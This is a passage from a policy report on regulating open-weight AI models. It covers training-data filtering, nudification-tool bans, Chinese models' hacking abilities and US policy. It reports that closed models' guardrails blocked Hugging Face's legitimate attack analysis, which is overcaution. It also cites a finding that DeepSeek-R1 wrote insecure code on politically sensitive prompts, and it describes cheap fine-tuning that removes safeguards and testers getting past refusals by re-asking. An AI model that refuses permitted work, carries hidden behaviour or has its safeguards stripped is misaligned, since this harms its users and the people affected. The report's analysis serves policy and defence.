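The most sobering study is by Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, which also took part in *Deep Ignorance*. It tested models trained on protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Developers usually release these models openly, and filtering the training data has been the main safeguard. The team left viral proteins out of the training data for models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The models became worse at tasks involving viral proteins and stayed about as good at most others. But further training on the missing sequences restored the lost performance at every size, and it cost less than $80 even for the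 largest model. The sequences are mostly public, so the need to obtain them offers little protection. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself and that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data.

The table compares how much further training each team applied.

| Study | Parameters | What the developer left out or removed | Further training | Outcome |
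|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Weapons-related biology | 305 million tokens | Substantial resistance |
| Roland and colleagues | 0.8 billion | Virology and three other subjects | About 0.5 million tokens | About as resistant as filtering |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering alone | 1 billion | Medicine | 0.10 million tokens | Restored |
| Glarou and Jaggi, with suppression | 1 billion | Medicine | 2.09 million tokens | Restored |
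| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Viral proteins | Under 1.4 billion tokens | Restored |

Filtering seems to have lasted 3,000 times longer in *Deep Ignorance* than in *DETER*, but the two studies measured different things. *Deep Ignorance* tested the model with questions. *DETER* counted the knowledge as restored once the model predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered model did, which may partly reflect learning the papers' style and vocabulary. Medicine is also broad and overlaps with the biology that was not filtered out. Roland and colleagues deliberately used only a small amount of further training, and they expect an attacker with more data or computation to recover part of what they removed.

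The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Concordia AI and Z.AI, calls filtering one of the most durable defences available, and these results fit that view. Filtering is more durable than the alternatives, which are very weak. None of the experiments used a model near the frontier, so it is still unknown how well filtering would hold up in frontier models.

### Whether small models are easier to protect

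A developer of small models can filter almost as easily as a developer of large ones. The computation needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, while the computation needed for training depends on that amount multiplied by the model's number of parameters. If the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* took 0.83% of the training computation at 6.9 billion parameters, it would take about 6% at 1 billion and about 0.01% at 405 billion, for the same mix of text. A company that trains models of several sizes can filter the text once and use the result for all of them.

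Filtering has less effect on a small model, though, because a small model would have learned less from the filtered-out text anyway. Maiwald and colleagues tested how well their models predicted the effects of mutations in viral proteins, and filtering made a significant difference only in the two largest models.

Small models take less computation to retrain. In the same study, restoring the ability to predict viral sequences took 0.29 to 0.44 × 10^18 operations at 150 million parameters and 14 to 24 × 10^18 at 3 billion, so a model 20 times the size took at least 30 times as much computation. Larger models do not always need more text, however. In *DETER*, with filtering alone, the largest model needed slightly fewer tokens than the smallest, and total computation rose only because each token required more.

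A very large model's size would give it limited protection. Suppose 305 million tokens were enough to remove the guardrails from any model. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% of peak speed, fine-tuning on that many tokens would cost about $65 for an 8-billion-parameter model and about $3,300 for Llama 3.1 405B. The difference would matter to a hobbyist but not to a funded group.

Small models raise two further problems for training-data filtering. They store fewer facts, so their users have more reason to supply documents in the prompt, where filtering gives no protection. Many small models are also trained on the outputs of larger ones. A developer that filters web text but then distils from an unfiltered model could reintroduce the knowledge it removed, so it has to filter those outputs too.

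### What a regulator could require and check

A regulator could start by requiring developers to document their filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful text, but none gave precise details of what they had removed, how much, how they had removed it or how well the filtering worked. More recently, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists the removal of duplicates, personal data and sexual content under safety filtering, but leaves filters for specific harms to future work. A buyer who read only that the data had been filtered for safety might wrongly assume that this covered weapons.

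A useful filing would list the subjects removed, the share of text removed at each stage of training and the filter's error rates. The regulator could check it by running the filter on a random sample of the training text and having experts read what got through. It could also question the finished model, fine-tune it on harmless text and question it again. If weapons knowledge reappeared, the developer had probably suppressed it instead of leaving it out of the training text. Some of the filing would have to stay confidential, because a collection of everything the filter removed would be useful to an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues withheld their collection for that reason.

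A serious objection to compulsory filtering is that the same methods can remove historical events or political viewpoints from training data, as *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) points out. The paper also notes that someone who filters a public dataset can influence other developers' models without their knowledge. Publishing the list of filtered subjects would make such abuse easier to notice but would not prevent it. A law would therefore need to define the subjects narrowly. Specialised weapons knowledge is the easiest to justify filtering, and filtering also works best on it.

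The most important requirement for durability tests is that developers state how much computation, data and skill the attacker had, whether the attacker could supply documents in the prompt, and what counted as success. Without these details, a claim that a guardrail "resists fine-tuning" means little. Outside testers should carry out the attacks, because developers' own results have often failed to hold up. Testing small models need not be expensive, since a guardrail that costs $50 to attack also costs about $50 to test, apart from the data and the testers' time.

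Current methods would probably fail a demanding test. A budget of $10,000 would pay for about 200 runs like those in *Deep Ignorance*, and an attacker who already had the right text might need only one. Failing should not automatically block a release, but the developer could not count on the guardrail and would have to show that the model is acceptable without it, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss.

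These tests are useful only if they are done before the weights are public. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release, in which a developer may share a model more openly after demonstrating its safety. Roland and colleagues' modules would suit such a system, because a developer could publish the model without its virology module and offer the complete version to vetted laboratories through a hosted service.

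Other ways of releasing only part of a model are less mature. Casper and colleagues describe splitting a model, so that users download most of it and the developer keeps the rest on its own servers. Attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part, and nobody knows how much that would cost for a large model. Encrypted models that only the developer can unlock are impractical beyond tens of millions of parameters. Delaying the release needs no new technology. A regulator can verify the delay by checking that outside testers had the weights and reported their results before anyone else could download the weights.

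## Image generators run on private computers

Governments have dealt with harmful use of image generators for longer than harmful use of any other kind of downloadable AI model. In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT appeared, the London company Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion, a model that turns written descriptions into pictures. Some people have since used such models to make sexual images of real women without their consent, and images of child sexual abuse. The laws that followed target what a tool is for, who supplies it and what people do with the results, mostly without regard to a model's size or training compute.

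### How small Stable Diffusion is

The first public version has about a billion parameters. At 16 bits its weights take up about 2 GB, and it ran on a gaming card with 10 GB of memory. The 6 × N × D formula is meant for language models, so chip time is a better guide to this model's training compute. Its developers reported 150,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips, which at 40% of peak speed gives

150,000 × 3,600 × (312 × 10^12) × 0.4 ≈ 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP

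That is about 1/150 of the European threshold for systemic risk and 1/1,500 of the American one. It is also below 10^23, the European figure for a general-purpose model. The total would exceed 10^23 if the chips had run at 60% of peak speed, but exceeding that figure brings only documentation duties. A threshold low enough to include Stable Diffusion would also cover language models small enough for a phone.

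The release came with a safety filter that checked finished pictures, but the filter was optional for anyone who ran the model locally. Stability AI later filtered sexual images out of the training data for version 2.0, an early use of the data filtering described in the previous section. People could still use the older versions. In August 2024 Runway, the company that had published version 1.5, removed it from Hugging Face, but other people already had copies.

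### What is known about the harm

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to get it removed, found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, including images of children under two. It counted 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. AI-generated images can also have real children as victims. The British government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* says offenders often start from pictures of real children, some of whom they know.

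These counts cover only what analysts found, so they partly reflect how hard the analysts looked. They also don't show how many of the images came from models on private computers.

In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. Using a broad definition, they linked 50 members to sexual deepfakes. Of these, 46 were women, or about one in six of the women in the Parliament. They found live manipulated images of eight members, all women. Another 22 members had pages that set their portrait or biography beside a link to a "nudification" tool, which makes a clothed person in a photograph appear naked. Many of the remaining results were search entries for pages that no longer existed or may never have held an image.

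Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that the ten most visited nudification websites attracted more than 38 million visits in October 2026, 6.3 million of them from the EU. At least two sent users' photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models.

Hosted image generators, like those with open weights, can be used to make sexualised deepfakes if their owners don't put guardrails in place. Köver (2026) writes in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that the greatest public outcry came early in 2026, when people used Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to make countless such images, some of them of children. Because Grok is a hosted service, its owner could have blocked those requests at any time.

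### The European ban

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that make realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. It also bans systems that make child sexual abuse material, including wholly synthetic material.

Under the text published by the Future of Life Institute, a provider breaks the law by supplying a system whose purpose is to make such material. A provider also breaks the law by supplying a system without adequate safeguards if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result, "without requiring significant technical modification". This second rule covers general chatbots and image generators. The recitals, in the text published by the Council of the EU, list acceptable safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. The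 safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably work. This duty applies to models of any size, including those that take up only 2 GB.

How the ban applies to open models depends largely on what counts as a significant modification. Providers have to allow for foreseeable ways to bypass a safeguard without significant modification, so a filter that users can leave out is probably inadequate. Fine-tuning is a harder case, and the Commission's guidelines on the ban are still in draft, with comments open until 8 January 2027. According to the recitals, what a provider can reasonably correct after misuse depends on how it released the system, for example as open source.

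Köver reports that anyone who deliberately modifies an open model, such as by removing its safeguards, is liable for the result, which counts as a new system. This is far stricter than the one-third rule for general-purpose models. It also partly addresses a concern of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, which had warned that holding the original developers liable for every misuse would stifle open research and leave the market to a few large companies.

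The ban on use does not seem to cover people who make the prohibited images at home for private use. It applies to a "deployer" who uses a system to make such material, and the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity. That would leave these cases to national criminal law.

The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* explains that national authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement, and that anyone can complain to them or go to court. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Jarovsky (2026) points out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the maximum for small companies is the lower of the two. A website with €2 million in turnover could therefore be fined at most €140,000. Its owners might treat that as a business cost, and an order to stop operating would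 hurt the site more.

On the first day of the ban, Mantzarlis could still reach nine of the ten sites from Germany and Italy. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that the tenth, which operated under Estonian law, appeared to be down. One day is too short to judge the ban, but not all the authorities were ready. Ireland, where Google and Meta have their European headquarters, had set up its AI office only five months earlier. According to Grüne (2026), a press release from Austria's Green party, Austria had not yet named an authority.

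Proving a breach is also hard. Mantzarlis tested ten sites with a computer-generated picture of a person, to avoid using a real person's photograph without permission. None rejected it because of its content. The sites' main precaution seemed to be asking users to confirm that they had consent. But this test cannot show whether a site would reject a photograph of a real person who had not consented. Mantzarlis suggests either letting regulators see fully how the sites process photographs or legally protecting tests that use donated images.

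### British offences covering the generator itself

Britain has made it a crime to possess AI models for creating child sexual abuse images. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April, has a section on *Child sexual abuse image-generators* that makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for creating such images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*.

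A second set of offences covers generators of fake intimate images. According to *Online Safety*, a summary by the law firm Osborne Clarke, such a generator can be a program, a service or "information in electronic form", a phrase that fits a file of model weights well.

Liability under British law depends on what someone made or adapted the model to do. A general image model like Stable Diffusion would not ordinarily qualify, but a copy fine-tuned to produce abuse images would, however little computation the fine-tuning took. The law therefore covers small modifications that compute-based rules do not cover. British law already prohibited making, possessing and distributing AI-generated abuse images, so the main addition is that police can act before the person has made any.

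Police still have to find the file and prove what it is for. The Act helps a little at the border, where customs officers can require anyone they reasonably suspect of carrying abuse material to unlock their devices. Inside the country, a model on an offline computer is as hard to find as any other hidden file.

The offence may also not be in force yet. In August 2026 the official statute database still marked *Child sexual abuse image-generators* as "Prospective", meaning it had not yet taken effect. In October the Home Office published *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), its guidance for police on the offences involving adults.

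Unlike the European ban, British law applies to private users. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Use and Access Act including new intimate image related offences* dates an earlier set of offences to 6 February 2026. These offences make it a crime to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one.

Strict possession laws complicate safety testing, because a developer who checks whether a model can make abuse images may commit a crime if it does. Britain has therefore passed a law letting companies check their safeguards. The EU ban also allows such tests where national law provides a defence.

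### American removal duties

The American Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, targets publication by making it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without consent, or to threaten to do so. The Act covers realistic AI-made images. The maximum prison sentence is two years for publishing an image of an adult and three years for an image of a minor. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' content have also had to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, enforces this duty.

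The Act does not prohibit the generator or cover an image that never leaves its maker's computer, although other federal laws apply to child abuse material. This makes the Act easier to enforce than a ban on models, because a published image is visible and a victim can point to it. But the victim has to find it first, and other people can copy it before the platform's deadline passes. UK Tech News' *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026) describes a similar 48-hour rule in Britain. The EU has no fixed deadline, which Shultz and colleagues count among the weaknesses of its approach.

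| | EU ban | British generator offences | Take It Down Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited act | Supplying a system meant for such material or lacking adequate safeguards; using one to make it | Making, adapting, possessing or supplying a purpose-made generator | Publishing or threatening to publish an image; failing to remove it |
| Who is liable | Providers and professional users | Anyone, including private individuals | The person who publishes; the platform |
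| How a breach comes to light | Complaints and tests of the service | Police investigations and searches of devices | A victim's report |
| Private use at home | Apparently not covered | Covered if the model is purpose-made | Not covered |

### The companies that suppliers depend on

A person can use a model on a private computer without anyone's help, but a business that sells the same ability to millions of people needs hosting, advertising, search results and a way to take payment. Mantzarlis found that the nudification sites relied on mainstream companies such as Cloudflare and Google, and that Meta ran advertisements for the platform behind one of the sites. The Greens also criticize Visa and Mastercard in their press release.

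On the day the ban took effect, the European Commission sent questions to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta under the Digital Services Act, whose strictest duties apply only to very large platforms and search engines. Shultz and colleagues point out that most of the sites they searched are small and many operators are outside the EU. They want app stores, payment providers, hosts and domain registrars to have a legal duty to check whom they serve. That would let regulators reach offshore sites through companies they can fine, though a company afraid of fines might also drop lawful adult businesses.

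Model-hosting sites distribute image generators and also run some of them. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes an audit by the European non-profit AI Forensics. Seven of the nine most popular image-editing tools on Hugging Face complied with a plain request to undress a woman, and only 3% of the tools audited had any moderation. These tools ran in the cloud, so Hugging Face could filter or disable them. Removing a file of model weights, however, would only prevent further downloads from its own site.

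There is some evidence that pressure on such companies works against individual suppliers. In May 2025 the largest website for sexual deepfakes closed permanently after a service provider dropped it. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudification sites in 2024, and within a year ten of the sites were offline or unavailable in California. Seizing a site's domain also cuts off access, although Shultz and colleagues found search results for 26 members of the European Parliament that still pointed to seized domains.

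The evidence that total supply has fallen is much weaker. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, a popular model-sharing site banned models designed to imitate real people. By July, the news site 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of them that users had re-uploaded to Hugging Face. Others may have disappeared. The traffic to nudification sites in October 2026 and the IWF's rising counts also show that supply remains large, but not how much larger it would have been if nobody had acted.

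Police have had some success where offenders deal with one another. In February 2025 Europol, the EU's police agency, announced that an operation against AI-generated child abuse material had identified 273 suspects and led to 25 arrests. The main suspect distributed the material through a website where users paid a small fee online for access, which gave investigators records to trace. Britain now requires platforms to remove users who share abuse material, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026). But someone who makes images and shares them with nobody leaves far fewer traces.

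### Repeated offences and single catastrophes

Enforcement of this kind works best against people who offend repeatedly. Suppose that an offender has a 2% chance of being caught on each occasion, and that the occasions are independent. After 100 occasions, the chance that police have caught the offender is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

Someone who uses a model for one attack faces only the 2% risk. The real figures are unknown, and the risk may be below 2% for an offender who stays offline, but the difference holds at any rate of detection. A business that depends on regular customers is even more exposed, because authorities can repeatedly pursue it and the companies that serve it.

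Legislators also have time to learn because the harm recurs. The European ban began to apply more than four years after Stable Diffusion was released, and many people suffered serious harm in that time. A single image may have been enough to harm each of them, and removing it could not undo the damage. But each later improvement in the law or its enforcement can still protect other people.

A biological attack could kill thousands of people the first time, before anyone had a case to learn from. Punishment afterwards would not help the victims, and it would not deter an attacker who expects to die. The British possession offence comes closest to a remedy, because it lets police act before anyone has used the model. Legislators could write a similar offence for language models adapted to help build weapons. But an abuse-image generator has almost no lawful use, whereas a model with detailed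 information about viruses is also useful to a vaccine laboratory, so prosecutors would have much more difficulty proving its owner's purpose.

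## Chinese open-weight models and the American response

Britain can prosecute someone for possessing an abuse-image generator because the person and the computer are in Britain. A government has much less power over a foreign company that publishes a model. California can fine a developer with offices, customers or money that its courts can reach. But if a developer in Beijing ignores the state's rules and uploads a model's weights, Californians can still download them, and a fine would not remove the copies.

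The problem is practical because Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models. Moonshot AI makes Kimi, Alibaba makes Qwen, Z.ai (also called Zhipu) makes GLM, and DeepSeek has followed V3 and R1 with V4-Pro.

### How far behind the Chinese models are

Government testers have concentrated on hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) on 70 short hacking tasks and several simulated networks. The institute compared each open model with the closed models that performed about as well and counted the months between their releases. The open models trailed by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for those released from January to September 2025.

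| Model | Announced | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | 5 months behind on short hacking tasks, more than 7 on a simulated network |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 4 months behind on short hacking tasks, nearly 7 on a simulated network |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Better at hacking than GLM-5.2, well below the frontier |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | 6 to 7 months behind on a combined hacking index |

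The K3 result is from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate route for the attacker, so the result shows a danger mainly to small, weakly protected systems. On 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so for 20 on average.

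GLM-5.3 is stronger than K3. Z.ai reported that it scored 54.4% on the same set of flaws, according to Baptista and Chen, compared with 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the 32% that the joint study had given K3. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the firm's best result for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

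Estimates of how far GLM-5.3 trails closed models differ. The table's figure of 6 to 7 months comes from Epoch AI's index, which Barry describes in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) cite an American developer's finding that the model builds complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier. Both estimates could be right, because building an attack on a known flaw is only one part of hacking. By either estimate, defenders have about half a year after a new ability appears in a closed model before a downloadable model has a similar one.

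Outside hacking the evidence is thinner. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

### Training compute and hardware

The joint assessment of K3 gives no training compute, but a rough guess is possible. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Suppose it uses the same share of them for each token as DeepSeek-V3 does (about 5.5%, or 154 billion), and that Moonshot trained it on 36 trillion tokens, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-8B:

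6 × (154 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP

That would be above the European threshold but only a third of the American one. Both assumptions could be wrong by a factor of two or more, and the guess leaves out reinforcement learning. If the guess is roughly right, SB 53 would not cover K3 even if Moonshot were based in San Francisco. A threshold of 10^25 would cover K3, but California would then have to find a way to enforce the law against Moonshot.

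K3 is also far too large for a personal computer. At 4 bits per parameter, its weights are 1,400 GB, which requires three servers with eight 80 GB chips each. Renting those 24 chips at $2 per chip-hour would cost $48 an hour. A small company or a criminal group can afford that, but both would normally rent from a cloud company that could ask who they are.

### What testers found about guardrails

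The guardrails on these models did little to stop hacking even before anyone tampered with them. In the joint study, K3 attempted every kind of attack the testers asked for. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, mostly when asked to reverse-engineer compiled software, but the UK AISI testers got past this by asking again. GLM-5.2 also helped build attacks, and it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models CAISI compared it with. However, it seemed harder to trick with clever prompts than other Chinese open models.

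In the joint study, the testers also switched off the closed American models' service guardrails, which downloaded models normally lack. The two House committees put the cost of removing the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model at a few thousand dollars of computing, consistent with the earlier estimate of about $3,300 for retraining Llama 3.1 405B.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, holding back the weights for about two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, and planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. That restriction works on Z.ai's own service, but it could protect the published weights only if the company had left those abilities out of them.

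A different concern is what a developer may have put into a model, deliberately or not. An essay in Just Security cites the security firm CrowdStrike, which found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. An ordinary test of coding ability wouldn't reveal this, because it wouldn't include such prompts.

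### American policy from 2024 to the summer of 2026

The federal government first considered the question under Biden's executive order, which asked the Commerce Department for advice on open weights. In July 2024 the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence either to justify restricting open-weight models or to rule out restrictions permanently. It recommended that the government leave them unrestricted for the time being, collect evidence on their risks, and be ready to act if those risks grew. At the time, the strongest open models came from Meta, an American company.

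By 2025 the concern was China. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) lists four measures that officials considered that year:

- adding Chinese AI developers to the Entity List, which restricts American companies' dealings with the foreign firms named on it
- an official warning about Chinese AI developers, to discourage American companies from using their models
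- an order allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches
- supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open models

Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all four. By July 2026, when Moonshot announced K3 at a fraction of the price of American models, some of those officials had left, and the idea of a ban returned.

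The administration then tried to separate the issue of open models from that of Chinese conduct. Officials defended open-weight models in general but accused Moonshot of copying an American one, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). In August the White House adopted a voluntary framework for reviewing closed models before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework explicitly does not restrict open models once they are public. By early September, Congress had advanced a bill that would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

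### The open letter and Anthropic's reply

Technology companies responded to talk of a ban with an open letter dated 24 July 2026. Most accounts credit Nvidia with organizing it, though Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, says Microsoft shepherded it. The letter had 25 signatories at first and 235 by 2 August. OpenAI and Google signed late, leaving Anthropic as the only leading American developer that had not signed.

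The letter, published as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), argues that open models let small organizations build on advanced AI without paying frontier prices, keep customers from depending on one supplier and allow outsiders to look for flaws. It concedes that a developer cannot control released weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. But it argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates its own points of failure. Many signatories have a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia, for example, sells more chips when more companies run their own models.

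An incident that month gave the letter's argument about defence some support. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, explains that their guardrails blocked the work because the evidence contained real attack commands and the models could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, so none of its sensitive data left the company, and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, when this would normally have taken days. Such privacy matters to many lawful users, including law firms and hospitals. The British institute also needs access to weights for some of its safety research.

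Anthropic published its position on 27 July in a post by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He opposes a ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous abilities a public good. He thinks barring American businesses from using open-weight models would do nothing to stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants tighter controls on chip exports, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

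Amodei rejects the letter's assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He argues that in biology, a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly from widely available materials, while producing and distributing a defence would take years. This is a strong objection to generalizing from software, where Hugging Face could analyse an attack within hours.

Critics doubt that Amodei's position is as moderate as it sounds. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accuses Anthropic of opposing a ban while trying to outlaw what makes open models good. He sees distillation as a form of learning and calls Anthropic's complaint hypocritical because the company built a library of pirated books and paid a large settlement over it. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* argues that action on distillation would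 let officials exclude Chinese models on unproven allegations while approving American and European ones. Amodei's post doesn't propose that, but it also doesn't explain how officials should establish that a model was distilled or what should happen if the model is already in use. Anthropic would benefit from strict rules because it sells only closed models and is one of the companies whose models the Chinese developers allegedly copied.

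### The distillation allegations

DeepSeek's small models showed how much a model can gain from training on a stronger model's outputs, a practice called distillation. American officials say that Chinese companies have distilled American models without permission. In April 2026 a White House memo, quoted by Lawfare, described campaigns that used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reports. They called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", according to CyberScoop.

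Training on billions of tokens of another model's answers could make a real difference. DeepSeek taught its small models to reason with about 4.3 billion tokens of R1's answers. That is only 0.03% of the 14.8 trillion tokens it used to pre-train V3, so distillation on this scale could improve the later stages of training but not replace pre-training. The volume alone does not show that distillation was the core of anyone's strategy.

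The case against K3 is weaker. Officials said Moonshot had copied Anthropic's Fable 5, and Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the company had built an internal platform for distilling American models. Moonshot denies distilling K3 from other models. The researcher Nathan Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to affect K3 much. Dean Ball of OpenAI, which competes with Moonshot, said distillation could not account for K3's performance. These objections are persuasive for Fable 5, but Moonshot could still have used older American models.

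China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson describes distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. This is a fair reply to the claim that all distillation is theft, but it doesn't address the narrower charge about proxy accounts. Training on a published model also differs from evading a company's access limits.

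Distillation is hard to prove because a request made for it can look like any other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by NPR (2026), compares detecting it to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack". But the copying, if it happens, takes place on American companies' services, where they can check customers, limit use and share information about suspicious accounts. The United States therefore has more power over distillation than over what people do with the finished weights.

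### What the House report found

The two House committees investigated American companies' use of Chinese models for seven months and published their findings on 20 November. They examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb runs customized Qwen models on servers in the United States, and one assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Anysphere had already acknowledged building a product on a Moonshot model. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer.

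The committees concluded that such use is already widespread but hard to track, and that companies choose these models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best. In the British tests, a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

The chairmen compare this with Huawei, whose cheap equipment spread through American telephone networks before Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. They expect Chinese models to be harder to trace than equipment, because a company can download, adapt and rename a model, then build it into another product. Chinese developers have also begun to require separate agreements from some large commercial users, so a model that is free today may not stay free.

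The comparison with telephone networks is only partly convincing. A telephone network depends on its supplier for parts and updates, whereas Airbnb can keep running its copy of Qwen if Alibaba disappears, and its data stays on American servers. Replacing a model can take months of work, but it doesn't require replacing physical equipment. The risk of hidden behaviour is a stronger argument. Nobody can yet inspect a model's weights well enough to rule out behaviour of the kind CrowdStrike reported, and a company that builds on the model may inherit it.

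The chairmen also point to misuse. In September and October attackers breached several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Like Hugging Face's defence, this is a single case, and neither shows whether attackers or defenders gain more from open models overall.

Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists the main ones of the committees' twelve proposals. The committees want an American open-weight programme, systematic testing of Chinese models, a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product. They would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, but they do not propose to stop Airbnb from using Qwen for customer service.

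### What the United States could enforce

The narrower proposals suit the government's powers. It can inspect a contractor, a power company or a cloud provider and penalize false statements, but it has no comparable way to monitor privately owned machines.

| Measure | Why it could work | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ban in federal contracts | Contractors must certify what they use and want to keep the work | Renamed copies that the contractor does not recognize |
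| Ban in critical infrastructure | Operators are known and already regulated | Models hidden inside suppliers' products |
| Duties for cloud hosts | The largest models need data-centre hardware | Foreign hosts and privately owned servers |
| Entity List | It deters business with the developer | Free downloads, which need no business with the developer |
| Ban on all private use | Cautious companies would obey | People who keep a copy on their own hardware |

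Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 even though its developer, Z.ai, is on the Entity List. Adding Moonshot or Alibaba to the list might deter more companies, particularly those that buy hosted access from the developer, but the published model files would remain available.

Duties for cloud hosts would reach further, since few users own enough hardware to run K3. The liability rule considered in 2025 would probably have worked as a ban, because no host can guarantee that a model is secure. A duty to know large customers and respond to reports of misuse would be easier to meet, but it would not cover a small Qwen model running on a laptop.

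A general ban on Chinese open-weight models would mostly restrict people who pose no threat. To avoid penalties, businesses would stop using the models, and American companies such as Hugging Face would lose a tool for defence. An attacker could keep an old copy or download a new one from a site abroad. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* calls such a ban nearly impossible to enforce, which is true of private use. But a ban could be quite effective among large companies, so the American developers that compete for those customers would gain from it.

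### What China requires of its developers

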